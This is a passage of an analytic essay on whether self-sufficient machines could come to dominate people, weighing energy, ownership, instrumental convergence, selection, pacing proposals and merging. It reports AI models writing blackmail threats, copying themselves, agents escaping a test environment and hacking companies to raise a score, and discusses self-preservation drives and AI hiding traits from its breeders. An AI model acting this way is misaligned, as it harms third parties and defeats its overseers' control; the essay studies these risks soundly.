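The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centers, including those that run AI systems, used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before. That was about 1.7 per cent of world consumption, which was 28,600 terawatt-hours according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Their average power use was 55 gigawatts, roughly a fifteenth of the 800 gigawatts that Yudkowsky estimated human bodies run on.

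Data centers use much of this electricity for work other than AI, such as handling email, films and bank records. ENGIE Resources' *Data Center Forecasts Continue to Rise* (2026) cites an estimate by the Electric Power Research Institute that AI accounts for 15 to 25 per cent of data centers' use. If that holds worldwide, AI uses between 0.25 and 0.4 per cent of the world's electricity. Consumption by data centers built for AI rose 50 per cent in 2025, and the IEA expects data centers of all kinds to use about 3 per cent of the world's electricity by 2030.

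The share is larger in the United States. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates it at 4.7 per cent in 2024 and forecasts 11.8 per cent in 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 per cent.

AI systems do not own the resources they use. Companies own the chips, the buildings and the weights, and an AI agent that buys something online spends a person's or a company's money. AI systems do make a few decisions for people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give product recommendations, trading and logistics as examples of choices already delegated to algorithms, but they think individual people still guide most economic activity.

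AI systems deny people access to resources every day, as when a bank's fraud detector blocks a card payment. But a bank employee can overrule the detector, and the bank can replace it. No AI system can yet keep a major resource from people who are determined to take it back.

### Energy as a measure of power

Some biologists explain dominance in terms of energy. In *Power, competition, and the nature of history*, Vermeij (2019) defines power as the rate at which an organism takes up and spends energy. He argues that organisms everywhere compete for locally scarce resources, and that winners gain or use more power than losers, which gives them more control over themselves and their surroundings. Powerful animals are typically large, fast, warm-blooded or social. A group can also be powerful when its individual members are not, as with social insects.

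Vermeij claims that this competition has made life as a whole more powerful. When one kind of organism gains power, its enemies and victims have to adapt, and some of them become more powerful too. Winners may also make their surroundings more productive, as grazing animals often do with the plants they eat. The fossil record gives some support to this claim. The volume of the largest organisms has increased by a factor of about a billion billion since life's early history, and the setbacks after mass extinctions took up less than 4 per cent of the past 540 million years. By his measure, technology and new sources of energy have made humans the most powerful species that has ever lived, both per person and in total.

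The American biophysicist Alfred Lotka argued in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922) that natural selection favors organisms that best capture available energy and direct it towards their own preservation. If all the energy is already in use, thrifty organisms have the advantage. If some is still untapped, organisms that can reach it will also spread, and the total flow of energy through living things will rise. He gave the example of farmers who learned to grow crops twice as fast and harvest them twice a year. The same land could then feed twice as many people, although no more crops would be standing in the fields at any one time.

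Machines that ran on desert sunlight would use energy that living things hardly use, so Lotka's reasoning suggests they would spread if they reproduced and varied enough for selection to work on them. But he expected the winners to become preponderant "in number or mass", which is dominance by abundance. He also called the paper preliminary and said he did not know the principle's exact limits.

Biologists still disagree about how energy affects evolution. In one view, all species have the same long-run fitness, measured by the energy in their surviving offspring, because they share a fixed energy supply. Vermeij and his co-authors reply in *Energetics and evolutionary fitness* (2025) that the fossil record shows that the supply has grown and that selection favors as much power as conditions allow.

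Even if Vermeij is right about evolution, power in his sense is different from control, as forests show. The land plants that Matej and colleagues modelled would fix about 62 billion tonnes of carbon a year. At roughly 40 kilojoules per gram of carbon, they would store energy at a rate of nearly 80 terawatts, about four times the rate at which people use it. Forests account for a large part of this, but a forest makes no decisions, and a logging crew that uses far less energy can cut it down. A forest blocks light from the seedlings beneath it, but it cannot offer them light in exchange for anything.

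The amount of energy that machines use is a poor measure of their control. Engineers in the control room of a national electricity grid use only a few kilowatts for their lights and screens, but they can cut off whole cities. A machine population that used half the world's electricity might still obey every order. However, machines with plenty of energy would find it easier to build whatever they needed to resist people.

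### The removal test

A better way to tell which of two groups has control is to ask whether, in a conflict, either could stop the other by force, and which would suffer more if the other withdrew.

| | Who could stop the other? | Who would suffer more from a withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|
| People and cattle | People | Housed cattle, which would starve |
| People and plants | People, in any particular place | People, who would starve |
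| A ruler and the workers | The ruler, unless the workers act together | The ruler |
| People and today's AI | People | AI, which would soon lose its power supply |
| People and self-sufficient machines | Uncertain | People, if machines ran their farms and power stations |

People dominate cattle by both measures, because they control the lives of cattle and could live on crops if all cattle vanished. But how much one side would suffer without the other is not enough to determine which is dominant. People would starve without plants, yet they are not dominated by their crops, which cannot withhold food to bargain.

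Workers can bargain in this way, but only if they act together. According to Roman tradition, the common people left Rome in 494 BC during a quarrel over debt and refused to fight for the city. The nobles could have punished any one commoner, but they could not replace an army, so they let the commoners elect officials to protect them.

Today people could stop AI, and AI would suffer more than people if the two were separated. Once machines were self-sufficient, people would suffer more, at least if they had come to rely on machines for food and power. But self-sufficiency would not necessarily change which side could stop the other.

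People might, however, be able to stop the machines but not dare to. Suppose, with invented figures, that a complete break with the machines would cost people 5 per cent of their income and the machines everything they had. People could then credibly threaten a break to get their way. If it would cost people 60 per cent and the machines only 2, the threat would not be credible, even if people had the weapons to carry it out. People could therefore lose most of their control while they were still physically able to stop the machines.

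### A single winner

Machines could gain control if one system, or a group working together, had what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. He thinks the holder might use it to form a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. That decision-maker could be a machine, a dictator or a democratic world government.

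Whether anyone gets such an advantage depends on the size of the leader's head start and how fast machines improve. A project six months ahead of its rival gains little if the step from human level to superintelligence takes ten years, but if the step takes a week, the project finishes before its rival begins. Bostrom considered a fast step quite likely. The main criticism is that improvement will probably take long enough for rivals to catch up, steal the methods or join forces. The delays in training and chip-making described earlier support this criticism.

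A slower process might still produce a single winner if growth compounds. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, ask whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose a country with a quarter of the world's output doubles its economy every year, while the other countries take two years to double theirs. It would produce more than all the others combined after just over three years. They suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could be worth a thirty-year technological lead, which would be enough for military dominance.

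A rich economy takes about thirty years to double at ordinary rates of growth. But a larger economy does not necessarily have better technology. The American economy is several times the size of Germany's, yet American technology is not decades ahead. The estimate makes more sense if the extra output comes from better technology rather than from robots building more of the same factories, though more factories would also mean more weapons. Davidson and MacAskill also think an authoritarian state might lose the race to human-level AI but then overtake the leader by building industry faster.

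The history of nuclear weapons is further evidence against the idea that control of resources leads to dominance. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had them, and it did not take over the world. Since then, even small nuclear states have been able to deter much larger ones. Bostrom argues that the reasons people hold back from using an advantage like the American monopoly may not apply to a machine. Leaders fear losing what they already have, cannot be sure how large their advantage is, and need the cooperation of officials and soldiers who may refuse. A machine might care only about gaining more, and copies of it might cooperate without argument.

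This reply is only partly convincing. A machine could remove the problem of disloyal soldiers, but it would still have to act on incomplete information about its enemies' submarines, without a chance to practice. The argument for a single winner is strongest if the leader can disable other countries' weapons. A general lead in intelligence or output does not guarantee that ability. If a government held the advantage, people would still be in charge until its machines stopped obeying it.

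### Losing leverage piece by piece

Machines could also gain control without anyone seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without people. Employers need workers, and shops need customers with wages to spend. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and pay for labor, by the measure they use, has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. They call a system, whether an AI or a whole society, "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want.

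States also depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that rulers extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. If taxes on AI output funded the state and AI systems did its policing, a government could ignore its citizens much more easily, partly because drones might obey an order to fire on a crowd that human soldiers could refuse.

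People would hand control to machines because each step would benefit whoever took it. A company that let AI choose its suppliers would beat one that waited for a manager to decide, and a country that automated its army would be safer than one that did not. People might grow richer for a long time while having less and less say, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*. In the worst case, which they call *absolute disempowerment*, people could no longer secure even basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence.

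The best existing evidence comes from *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Their governments can often buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and give less attention to everyone else. Norway is a counterexample, since it earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the need for citizens that helped create them. But Norway still taxes its citizens and relies on them to work and fight, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state needs almost none of them.

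The economy, the state and culture may fail to keep each other in check. If companies stopped paying people, the state could tax the machines and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on the state's goodwill just when it had less reason to care about them. Companies can also use their wealth to influence the state and culture, as tobacco companies did for decades to sway governments and public opinion.

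People might also notice what was happening and stop it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that would slow it down, so in their account society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. But people decide whether to use a new technology, as the historian Alex Roland has pointed out.

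Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumor can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their savings. Similarly, fear of losing control to machines might cause strikes, bans or wars well before machines could take control. The IEA reports that communities are already pushing back against new data centers, which is a small sign of resistance.

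Kulveit and colleagues argue that those who resist the pressure to automate will eventually lose out to those who do not. They do not show that this must happen, since a law that bound every competitor would remove much of the pressure. Nor does Jedlička show that resistance would succeed. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in the 1810s, but the government sent thousands of soldiers against them and the factories stayed. Timing probably matters a great deal, because a general strike would lose nearly all its force once people did almost none of the work.

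Another objection is that people could ask well-behaved AI systems to warn them and help them coordinate. Kulveit and colleagues answer that society could drift even if every system followed its instructions, because those instructions would come from competing companies and states. That seems right for systems that do only what their owners ask, but it is less clear for systems that give ordinary people honest advice about where society is heading, which would at least help them notice that they were losing leverage.

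Control of resources might leave no single machine in charge. As with the rival lineages discussed earlier, machines as a group could still dominate people who had no way to overrule them.

### Whether ownership would protect people

People might do no work and still own the machines, collect the profits and give the orders, but only if others respected their ownership. A landlord who has never seen a building can collect rent from it because courts and police will act against a tenant who does not pay. If machines did the work of the courts and police, people's ownership would hold only to the extent that the machines chose to enforce it.

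Property rights can protect owners who have no power to defend what they own. A small child can inherit an estate, and the guardians who run it usually hand it over when the child grows up. Pensioners own a large share of the wealth in rich countries, and younger workers do not seize it. The economist Robin Hanson has argued along these lines that machines might leave human property alone, because they would rely on the same laws to settle their own disputes and because robbing one group of owners would make the others feel unsafe.

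But pensioners vote, and younger workers expect to be old one day, whereas machines would not expect to become human. A group can also keep strict property law for its own members and ignore the claims of outsiders, as European settlers often did with native peoples' land. So Hanson's argument holds only if the machines would find it hard to separate human property from their own.

Egypt's Mamluks are a precedent for workers taking over from the people who bought them. The sultans built their army from these soldiers, whom they bought as enslaved boys, trained and usually freed. In 1250 Mamluk officers killed the sultan and took power, and their successors ruled Egypt until 1517. The comparison with machines is loose, since the Mamluks had human ambitions, but it shows that a legal claim to someone's service gives little protection when only the people it binds could enforce it.

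People could also lose control of what they own without a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people might keep an income from capital while AI systems made more and more economic decisions, too quickly and in too much detail for owners to follow. An owner who always approves what the machines propose, and could not judge the alternatives, has little influence over the decisions despite having the right to make them.

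### Companies and states

People already live with powerful organizations that no individual controls. In *I Think, Therefore AI*, the computer scientist Daniel Hillis (2015) compares thinking machines to governments and corporations, which people built to serve the common good and which have developed their own goals. A large company has more of all four parts of control than today's AI. It uses resources, owns them in its own name, decides what to do with them, and can call the police to keep others out. Even its chief executive has limited control over it, since one who tried to work against its profits would probably lose the job.

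Hillis nevertheless thinks organizations still serve people, though imperfectly, and that the world could not feed itself without them. This may be a reason to expect that people could also live with machines whose goals did not quite match theirs. People have had a long time to learn to restrain companies through competition, taxes, courts and, if necessary, breakups.

Every company and state still relies on people to sign orders, drive trucks and guard gates, and any of them can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Staff and their families also breathe the same air as everyone else, so a company that poisoned a city's air would poison them too. An organization staffed by machines would lose these restraints even if its legal form stayed the same.

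Machines might also control property without owning it, by running companies. If an AI system made all of a company's decisions and the human directors only signed the papers, the system would control the company's property without any change in the law on what a machine may own. The shareholders could still vote to replace the system, as long as they noticed a reason to and had another way to run the business.

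## The argument that independent machines would become dominant

Machines that ran companies, farms and power stations would have the means to dominate people. Whether they would do so also depends on what they tried to achieve and whether anyone stopped them. The argument that they would become dominant has five premises:

1. Machines will come to exceed people in the abilities that gave people their position.
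2. They will be able to sustain and enlarge themselves without people.
3. Some of them will act so as to gain resources.
4. People will not prevent it.
5. Rivalry among machines will not hand control back to people.

The conclusion that machines will dominate people by control follows only if the resources in premise 3 include some that people want to keep. Machines that got everything they needed from Mars, as in Potapov's proposal, could satisfy the premise without overruling anyone.

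Most of the evidence on premises 1 and 2 has already come up. Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, predicted that machines would probably one day think better than people, but added that they were still very bad at it outside a few narrow domains. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that AI is now surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". Premise 1 therefore looks likely, although models are still worse at choosing research goals than at pursuing them. The main doubt about premise 2 is when, if ever, it will come true. Cotra expects it to within ten years, while Lee thinks it may never happen.

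Even someone who finds every premise likely may reasonably doubt the conclusion. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is about 59 per cent. The overall chance that machines will become dominant could be higher, because it could happen in other ways. Machines might gain control while still needing people, or people might gradually hand it over, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, without any machine trying to take it.

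### Resources as a means to other ends

Premise 3 is already true in a weak sense, since an AI agent that buys more computing time for a company is acting to gain resources. The argument requires a stronger version, in which some machines acquire resources and keep them even when people object.

The usual argument for the stronger version is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would all find resources and self-preservation useful. A machine meant to cure a disease and one meant to win lawsuits could both do better with more money and computers, and neither could do anything if someone switched it off. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in *The Selfish Machine?*. He wrote in 2008 that AIs would have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their makers explicitly built them otherwise. Bostrom developed the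 thesis in *Superintelligence*, adding that most agents would have reason to protect their present goals from change and to improve their own thinking and technology.

The AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues later put part of this argument in mathematical form. Suppose a machine can either let its operators switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which leaves four others open. If its goal ranks the five outcomes at random, the highest-ranked outcome will be one of those four in 80 per cent of cases. With more money and computers, the machine might have 99 outcomes open to it if it kept running, and 99 per cent of random goals would then favor staying on.

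However, developers do not pick goals at random, so the calculation applies only if training leaves a machine with goals that nobody chose. It also does not show how much a machine would try to seize. A robot sent to fetch one cup of coffee gains nothing by seizing a coffee plantation, and trying would probably get it shut down. Instrumental convergence is most worrying for machines with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, and companies have obvious reasons to build those.

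The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun rejected this argument in a 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in their primate ancestors. In their view, intelligence is a means of reaching goals but does not supply them, so it does not create a wish to dominate. Female Asian elephants are very intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance to win mates. Zador and LeCun took this as a sign that the urge has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They added that machines did not evolve by natural selection, so they have no survival instinct unless someone gives them one. *Instrumental succession*, a paper from August 2026, similarly objects that much speculation about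 AI assumes machines will behave like living things.

Zador and LeCun may well be right that machines would have no urge to dominate, but instrumental convergence does not depend on one. A railway company that wants a straight line between two cities will try to move the farmers in between, even though nobody at the company wants to dominate them. Elephants show that some clever animals do not seek rank for its own sake, but they do not show what a clever machine would do if people stood between it and its goal. Zador and LeCun's conclusion that robots will stay under human command even in the worst case goes well beyond their evidence.

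The philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a different objection in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), arguing that instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. His best example, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, is the chess computer. After decades of improvement, chess programs now far outplay every grandmaster, but they are no harder to control.

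This is good evidence that skill alone does not produce ambition, but it is weaker evidence about AI agents. As Boudry explains in his paper with Friederich, a chess program has no *situational awareness*. It has no representation of what it is, how people trained it or how it affects the world, so it could not work out that being switched off would make it lose the game. Boudry and Friederich report that many people expect developers to build systems with this awareness, because such systems would be much more useful.

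### Selection

Machines might also come to seek resources because the ones that did so left more copies of themselves. In *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm*, Pagel (2015) argues that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive or reproduce, and that computers do not mind being switched off. But he accepts that machines could become self-interested if they had to compete for electricity or fuel and could change their own behavior.

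Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that something like this competition has begun. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, some kinds must survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring must resemble their parents. Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet all three, because there are many of them, some suit their surroundings better, and developers copy features of the successful ones. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, so he expects the most selfish systems to win.

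A small advantage would be enough if copying were fast. Suppose that one AI system in a thousand is acquisitive, and that acquisitive systems leave 10 per cent more copies in each generation than the others do. After n generations:

acquisitive systems / other systems = (1 / 999) × 1.1ⁿ

The two kinds become equally common after about 73 generations. That would take about 1,800 years at 25 years a generation, as with people, but less than a year and a half for software that someone copied every week.

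Selection can work on software. Boudry describes Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody decides which programs succeed, and parasites, parasites of parasites, and deception have evolved among them.

The psychologist Blackmore (2015) takes the idea further. She thinks that ideas and habits, or *memes*, replicate in human brains much as genes replicate in bodies, and that digital information is becoming a new replicator that spreads through machines. On this view, people are mistaken in thinking that they design machines and give them their motives. The driving force is whatever gets information copied, and people help because they like what the machines offer. Her evidence is how fast phones, videos and photos were multiplying in 2015, but they would also have multiplied very fast if people had simply wanted them.

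### Whether people breed machines like dogs

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's three conditions, but note that dogs do too. Breeders have long selected dogs for meekness and obedience, and they kill aggressive ones or keep them from breeding. When people control reproduction, they can select for the opposite of selfishness, and so far people have decided which AI systems to develop, copy and drop. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks proves only that selection in the broad sense, which includes breeding, applies to AI, but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

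The earlier calculation illustrates their point. If people inspect every generation and remove a share c of the acquisitive systems, the 1.1 in the formula becomes 1.1 × (1 − c). This falls below 1 once people remove more than about 9 per cent, and acquisitive systems then grow rarer in every generation, just as a herd can improve even if breeders miss most of the bad animals. But if people remove only 5 per cent, acquisitive systems still become as common as the rest, in about 157 generations instead of 73.

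The reply therefore depends on how well people can detect the trait. A system that knew its breeders were looking for the trait might hide it. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would already have to be somewhat selfish to hide its selfishness, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. They also think the trait would have to build up over many generations without the designers ever responding effectively. This answers Hendrycks, who relies on selection, but instrumental convergence could produce the first selfish systems without any selection.

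Bred machines could also be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich note that some people breed dogs to fight, and that an army could breed AI systems for killing. Such machines would still be domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, because people would control their reproduction.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the comparison with dogs is too reassuring. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without people. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that farmers kept control because they bred for traits that did not affect that control. Giving more milk, for example, does not help a cow escape. Developers, however, select AI for cognitive capacity,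 which may be what a machine needs to escape.

They also point out that nobody controls the copying of models whose weights anyone can download. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers with different tastes bred medieval crops and dogs, and that this still counts as breeding. Having many different breeders may even make it less likely that all AI systems will develop the same selfish traits. He adds that even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves, agents produce successors mainly according to their scores on programming tests that people chose.

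Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) make what seems a better objection in *Reply to Boudry*. Breeders of very complicated systems can judge them only by how they behave, and may never see a rare but catastrophic failure. If a model fails badly once in a million uses, a developer who tries it 100,000 times has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no such failure. A billion uses would produce about a thousand.

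Boudry and Friederich's argument is also strongest for machines that people breed, whereas premise 2 supposes machines that could reproduce without people. That ability alone would not end domestication, since cows can mate without a farmer and farmers still decide which ones do. But if people lost control of the machines' reproduction, Boudry and Friederich agree that blind competition among the machines would be a grave danger. They call this "going feral". The outcome might be milder than they fear, because machines intelligent enough to plan their own evolution might not leave it to blind selection. A reader of Boudry's essay also pointed out that feral dogs keep many of the traits breeders gave them, such as wagging their tails.

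### What tests of AI systems show

Tests in 2025 and 2026 support the weak version of premise 3 much better than the strong one. Models have written deceptive messages and blackmail threats in invented scenarios, and Müller and colleagues cite tests in which models copied themselves without explicit instructions or broke into other computers to do it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

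Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of behavior, because access to other computers was useful for a goal that had nothing to do with power. But the goal was a score on a single test, and the report does not suggest that the agents tried to keep what they had gained. Copied models also still ran on hardware that people built and powered.

Boudry thinks that much apparent deception is storytelling. Models learn from human writing, so a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would write, just as it will declare its love in a romance. This may explain many of the blackmail threats, though a break-in at a company is real even if the model was playing a part. Behavior that depends on the story should come and go with the prompt, whereas a machine that was gradually gathering power would have to act consistently across many situations. Boudry adds that companies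 retrain their models when they find such behavior, so the behavior currently makes a model less likely to leave successors.

### Whether people would prevent it

People could make premise 4 false without defeating machines in a fight. They could decline to build machines that don't depend on people, build such machines slowly enough to check each step, or keep control of something the machines need, such as chip-making equipment.

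On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to back international work on tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist and Amodei, who heads Anthropic. As Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the signers want the tools to exist in case a slowdown becomes necessary. They do not ask for an immediate one.

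*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other in September. In November Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators working inside the companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully improving itself, and let the pace of development be governed more generally. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day.

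Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that governments have the power to block training or release. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI propose shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. VandeHei and Allen quote Altman and Brockman's warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The shared limits would come closest to preventing premise 1 from becoming true, while Amodei's wait would only delay it.

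The effect of the wait depends on how long a generation of models takes. If training takes three months and companies then wait two or three more, each generation takes five or six months, and ten generations would take four to five years instead of two and a half. The real delay would probably be shorter, because companies could use the time for other research. The extra years would matter only if people used them to learn how to check their machines or to decide which ones not to build.

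Competition is the main reason to doubt that any of this will happen. Axios compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. The table gives invented values for one company's results.

| | If its rival slows down | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 3 | 1 |
| It races | 4 | 2 |

Each company gains 1 by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they slowed down. A law with a fine worth 1.5 would make slowing down the better choice, since racing would then bring 2.5 instead of 4 if the rival slowed down, and 0.5 instead of 2 if the rival raced. If inspectors caught only half the violations, the fine would have to be worth more than 2. This is why Amodei wants the rules in law, and why evaluators inside companies would help to enforce them.

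The companies' statements suggest that the table may be too pessimistic. If their leaders believe that winning a race could make them lose control of their machines, racing alone may be worth 2.5 to them instead of 4. Each would then prefer to slow down as long as the other did, and they would mainly need a way to check that the other was slowing down. Amodei also describes a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices attract recruits and rivals copy those practices. His evidence is his experience of hiring at Anthropic. The company has also delayed some training, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

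Governments have been less enthusiastic. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning it would let the leading companies write rules to suit themselves. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Money is another obstacle, because roughly 40 per cent of the stock market now depends on hopes for AI, according to Axios.

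A national law would not bind other countries, and Axios reports that American companies and officials fear losing the lead to China. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The September version of his plan included coordination with China on safety and continued limits on chip exports. These aims may conflict, because China has less reason to slow down for a country that is trying to keep it behind.

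Scientists have sometimes paused dangerous work without a law requiring it. In 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the following year. This is an encouraging precedent for a short pause, but few companies then had money at stake, and the work resumed. Preventing machines from ever becoming dominant would require limits that lasted through changes of government, recessions and wars.

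Blackmore doubts that people would keep such limits, because they value what machines give them too highly. People have accepted limits on useful products before, such as the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but those had substitutes. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that companies will not stop on their own, but much weaker evidence that governments could not stop them. Premise 4 is also a forecast of people's choices, and hearing the argument may lead some of them to choose differently.

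### Whether people could hold the balance

Machines may not act on behalf of machines as a group, just as mammals do not act on behalf of all mammals. If AI systems serve different owners or have different goals, people might use some of them to restrain the rest.

Several writers expect AI to help protect people from other AI. According to *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant at least as intelligent as any system trying to manipulate them, which would block such attempts as a filter blocks spam. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Amodei thinks well-built AI will be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

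Boudry makes a similar case about machines that reproduce in the wild. He accepts an argument by Müller and colleagues that trying to destroy such machines would favor the ones hardest to destroy, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. But he expects docile AI systems to hunt the feral ones in a long contest without a final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Parasites and predators rarely wipe out the species they feed on. Boudry acknowledges that people are an exception, having driven many large animals extinct, but replies that those animals had no intelligent allies.

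Such a balance would help people only if their allies were loyal. The Tlaxcalans helped Cortés win and then came under Spanish rule themselves. An AI system that helped people defeat a rival system might likewise be able to rule them afterwards. If it remained loyal, people would keep control because at least one powerful machine was aligned, and its rivalry with the others would matter less.

People without loyal machines could still be useful to rival blocs of machines for a while. Suppose two blocs have strengths of 50 and 45, and people can add 6 to either. People can then decide the outcome, because 6 is more than the gap between the blocs. If both blocs double in strength and people do not, the gap grows to 10 and people can no longer decide the outcome. In an economy that doubled every year, people would lose this influence in less than a year.

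The blocs might also reach an agreement. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, rival European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African state was represented. Rival lineages of machines might agree to a similar division, since all of them would lose something in a war.

Prolonged rivalry could even make matters worse for people. If blocs of machines had to compete for survival, one that set aside land and electricity for people would have less of both for its own growth. This would bring back the selection that Hendrycks fears, after people had lost control over which machines reproduced. Lo and Zhao model how machines under such selection might treat people.

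Premise 5 therefore seems likely if no powerful machines are loyal to people, and doubtful if some are. Koçak and colleagues used language models to analyze 209 conclusions about existential risk from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, which suggests that evidence could narrow the disagreement. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they differ on how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require complex software that never failed.

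### Merging with the machines

All five premises treat people and machines as separate parties. Chris Anderson rejected this in his 2015 answer for Edge, where he called "us versus the machines" the wrong mental model. He argued that intelligence grows by making connections, just as a society can be smarter than any of its members. He concluded that an intelligent machine would gain more by drawing on people than by destroying them. He thought this had already begun, since he spent 45 minutes each morning answering invitations from his computer and felt he gave up much of his will to it.

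This kind of merger has a precedent in biology. The mitochondria that supply energy in human cells descend from free-living bacteria that moved into larger cells more than a billion years ago. Blackmore asks whether something similar is happening to people. According to the German science news service idw, the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg imagine a combined system in which people provide energy and reproduction and AI handles the information. The machines in that system would not be independent, because they would still need people for energy and reproduction.

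Mitochondria are a less comforting precedent than they first seem, because a merger can end the contest and still leave one side in charge. Human mitochondria keep only 37 genes, while their ancestors had thousands, and they cannot live outside a cell. They have flourished in number but control very little.

Anderson partly concedes this. He expects people's distinctive contribution to the whole to "gradually fade", and thinks that by then they may not care. Something similar has already happened in the chess teams that Cotra described, where the person can only defer to the computer. If the machine part of a hybrid did nearly all the thinking, removing the human part might not change any of its decisions, and premises 3 to 5 would apply to the machine part much as before.

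A hybrid of people and AI might not be a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that such a combination might have some properties of an evolutionary individual and still need further organization to count as a cognitive one. Two parties that share a body or a phone can want different things. Some people would also refuse to merge, and their position relative to the hybrids would be much like that of people relative to machines in the original argument. Merging would defeat the argument only if human wishes continued to decide what the hybrids did.

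### The objection from typicality

The physicist Raphael Bousso raised a different objection in his answer to the same Edge question. He reasoned that people should expect to be typical among intelligent beings, since most intelligent beings are. If thinking machines replaced people with a much larger or longer-lived civilization, everyone alive today would be among the very first intelligent observers on Earth. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so he concluded that such a successor is very unlikely.

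The argument belongs to a family that the philosopher John Leslie and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made well known. One version starts from the number of people born so far, which is roughly 100 billion. Suppose there are two possibilities, a small future in which 200 billion observers ever live and a large one in which 200 trillion do. If a person is equally likely to be any of them, the chance of being the 100-billionth is 1 in 200 billion in the small future and 1 in 200 trillion in the large one. Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a belief, then says:

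odds of large over small = prior odds × (200 billion / 200 trillion) = prior odds × 1/1000

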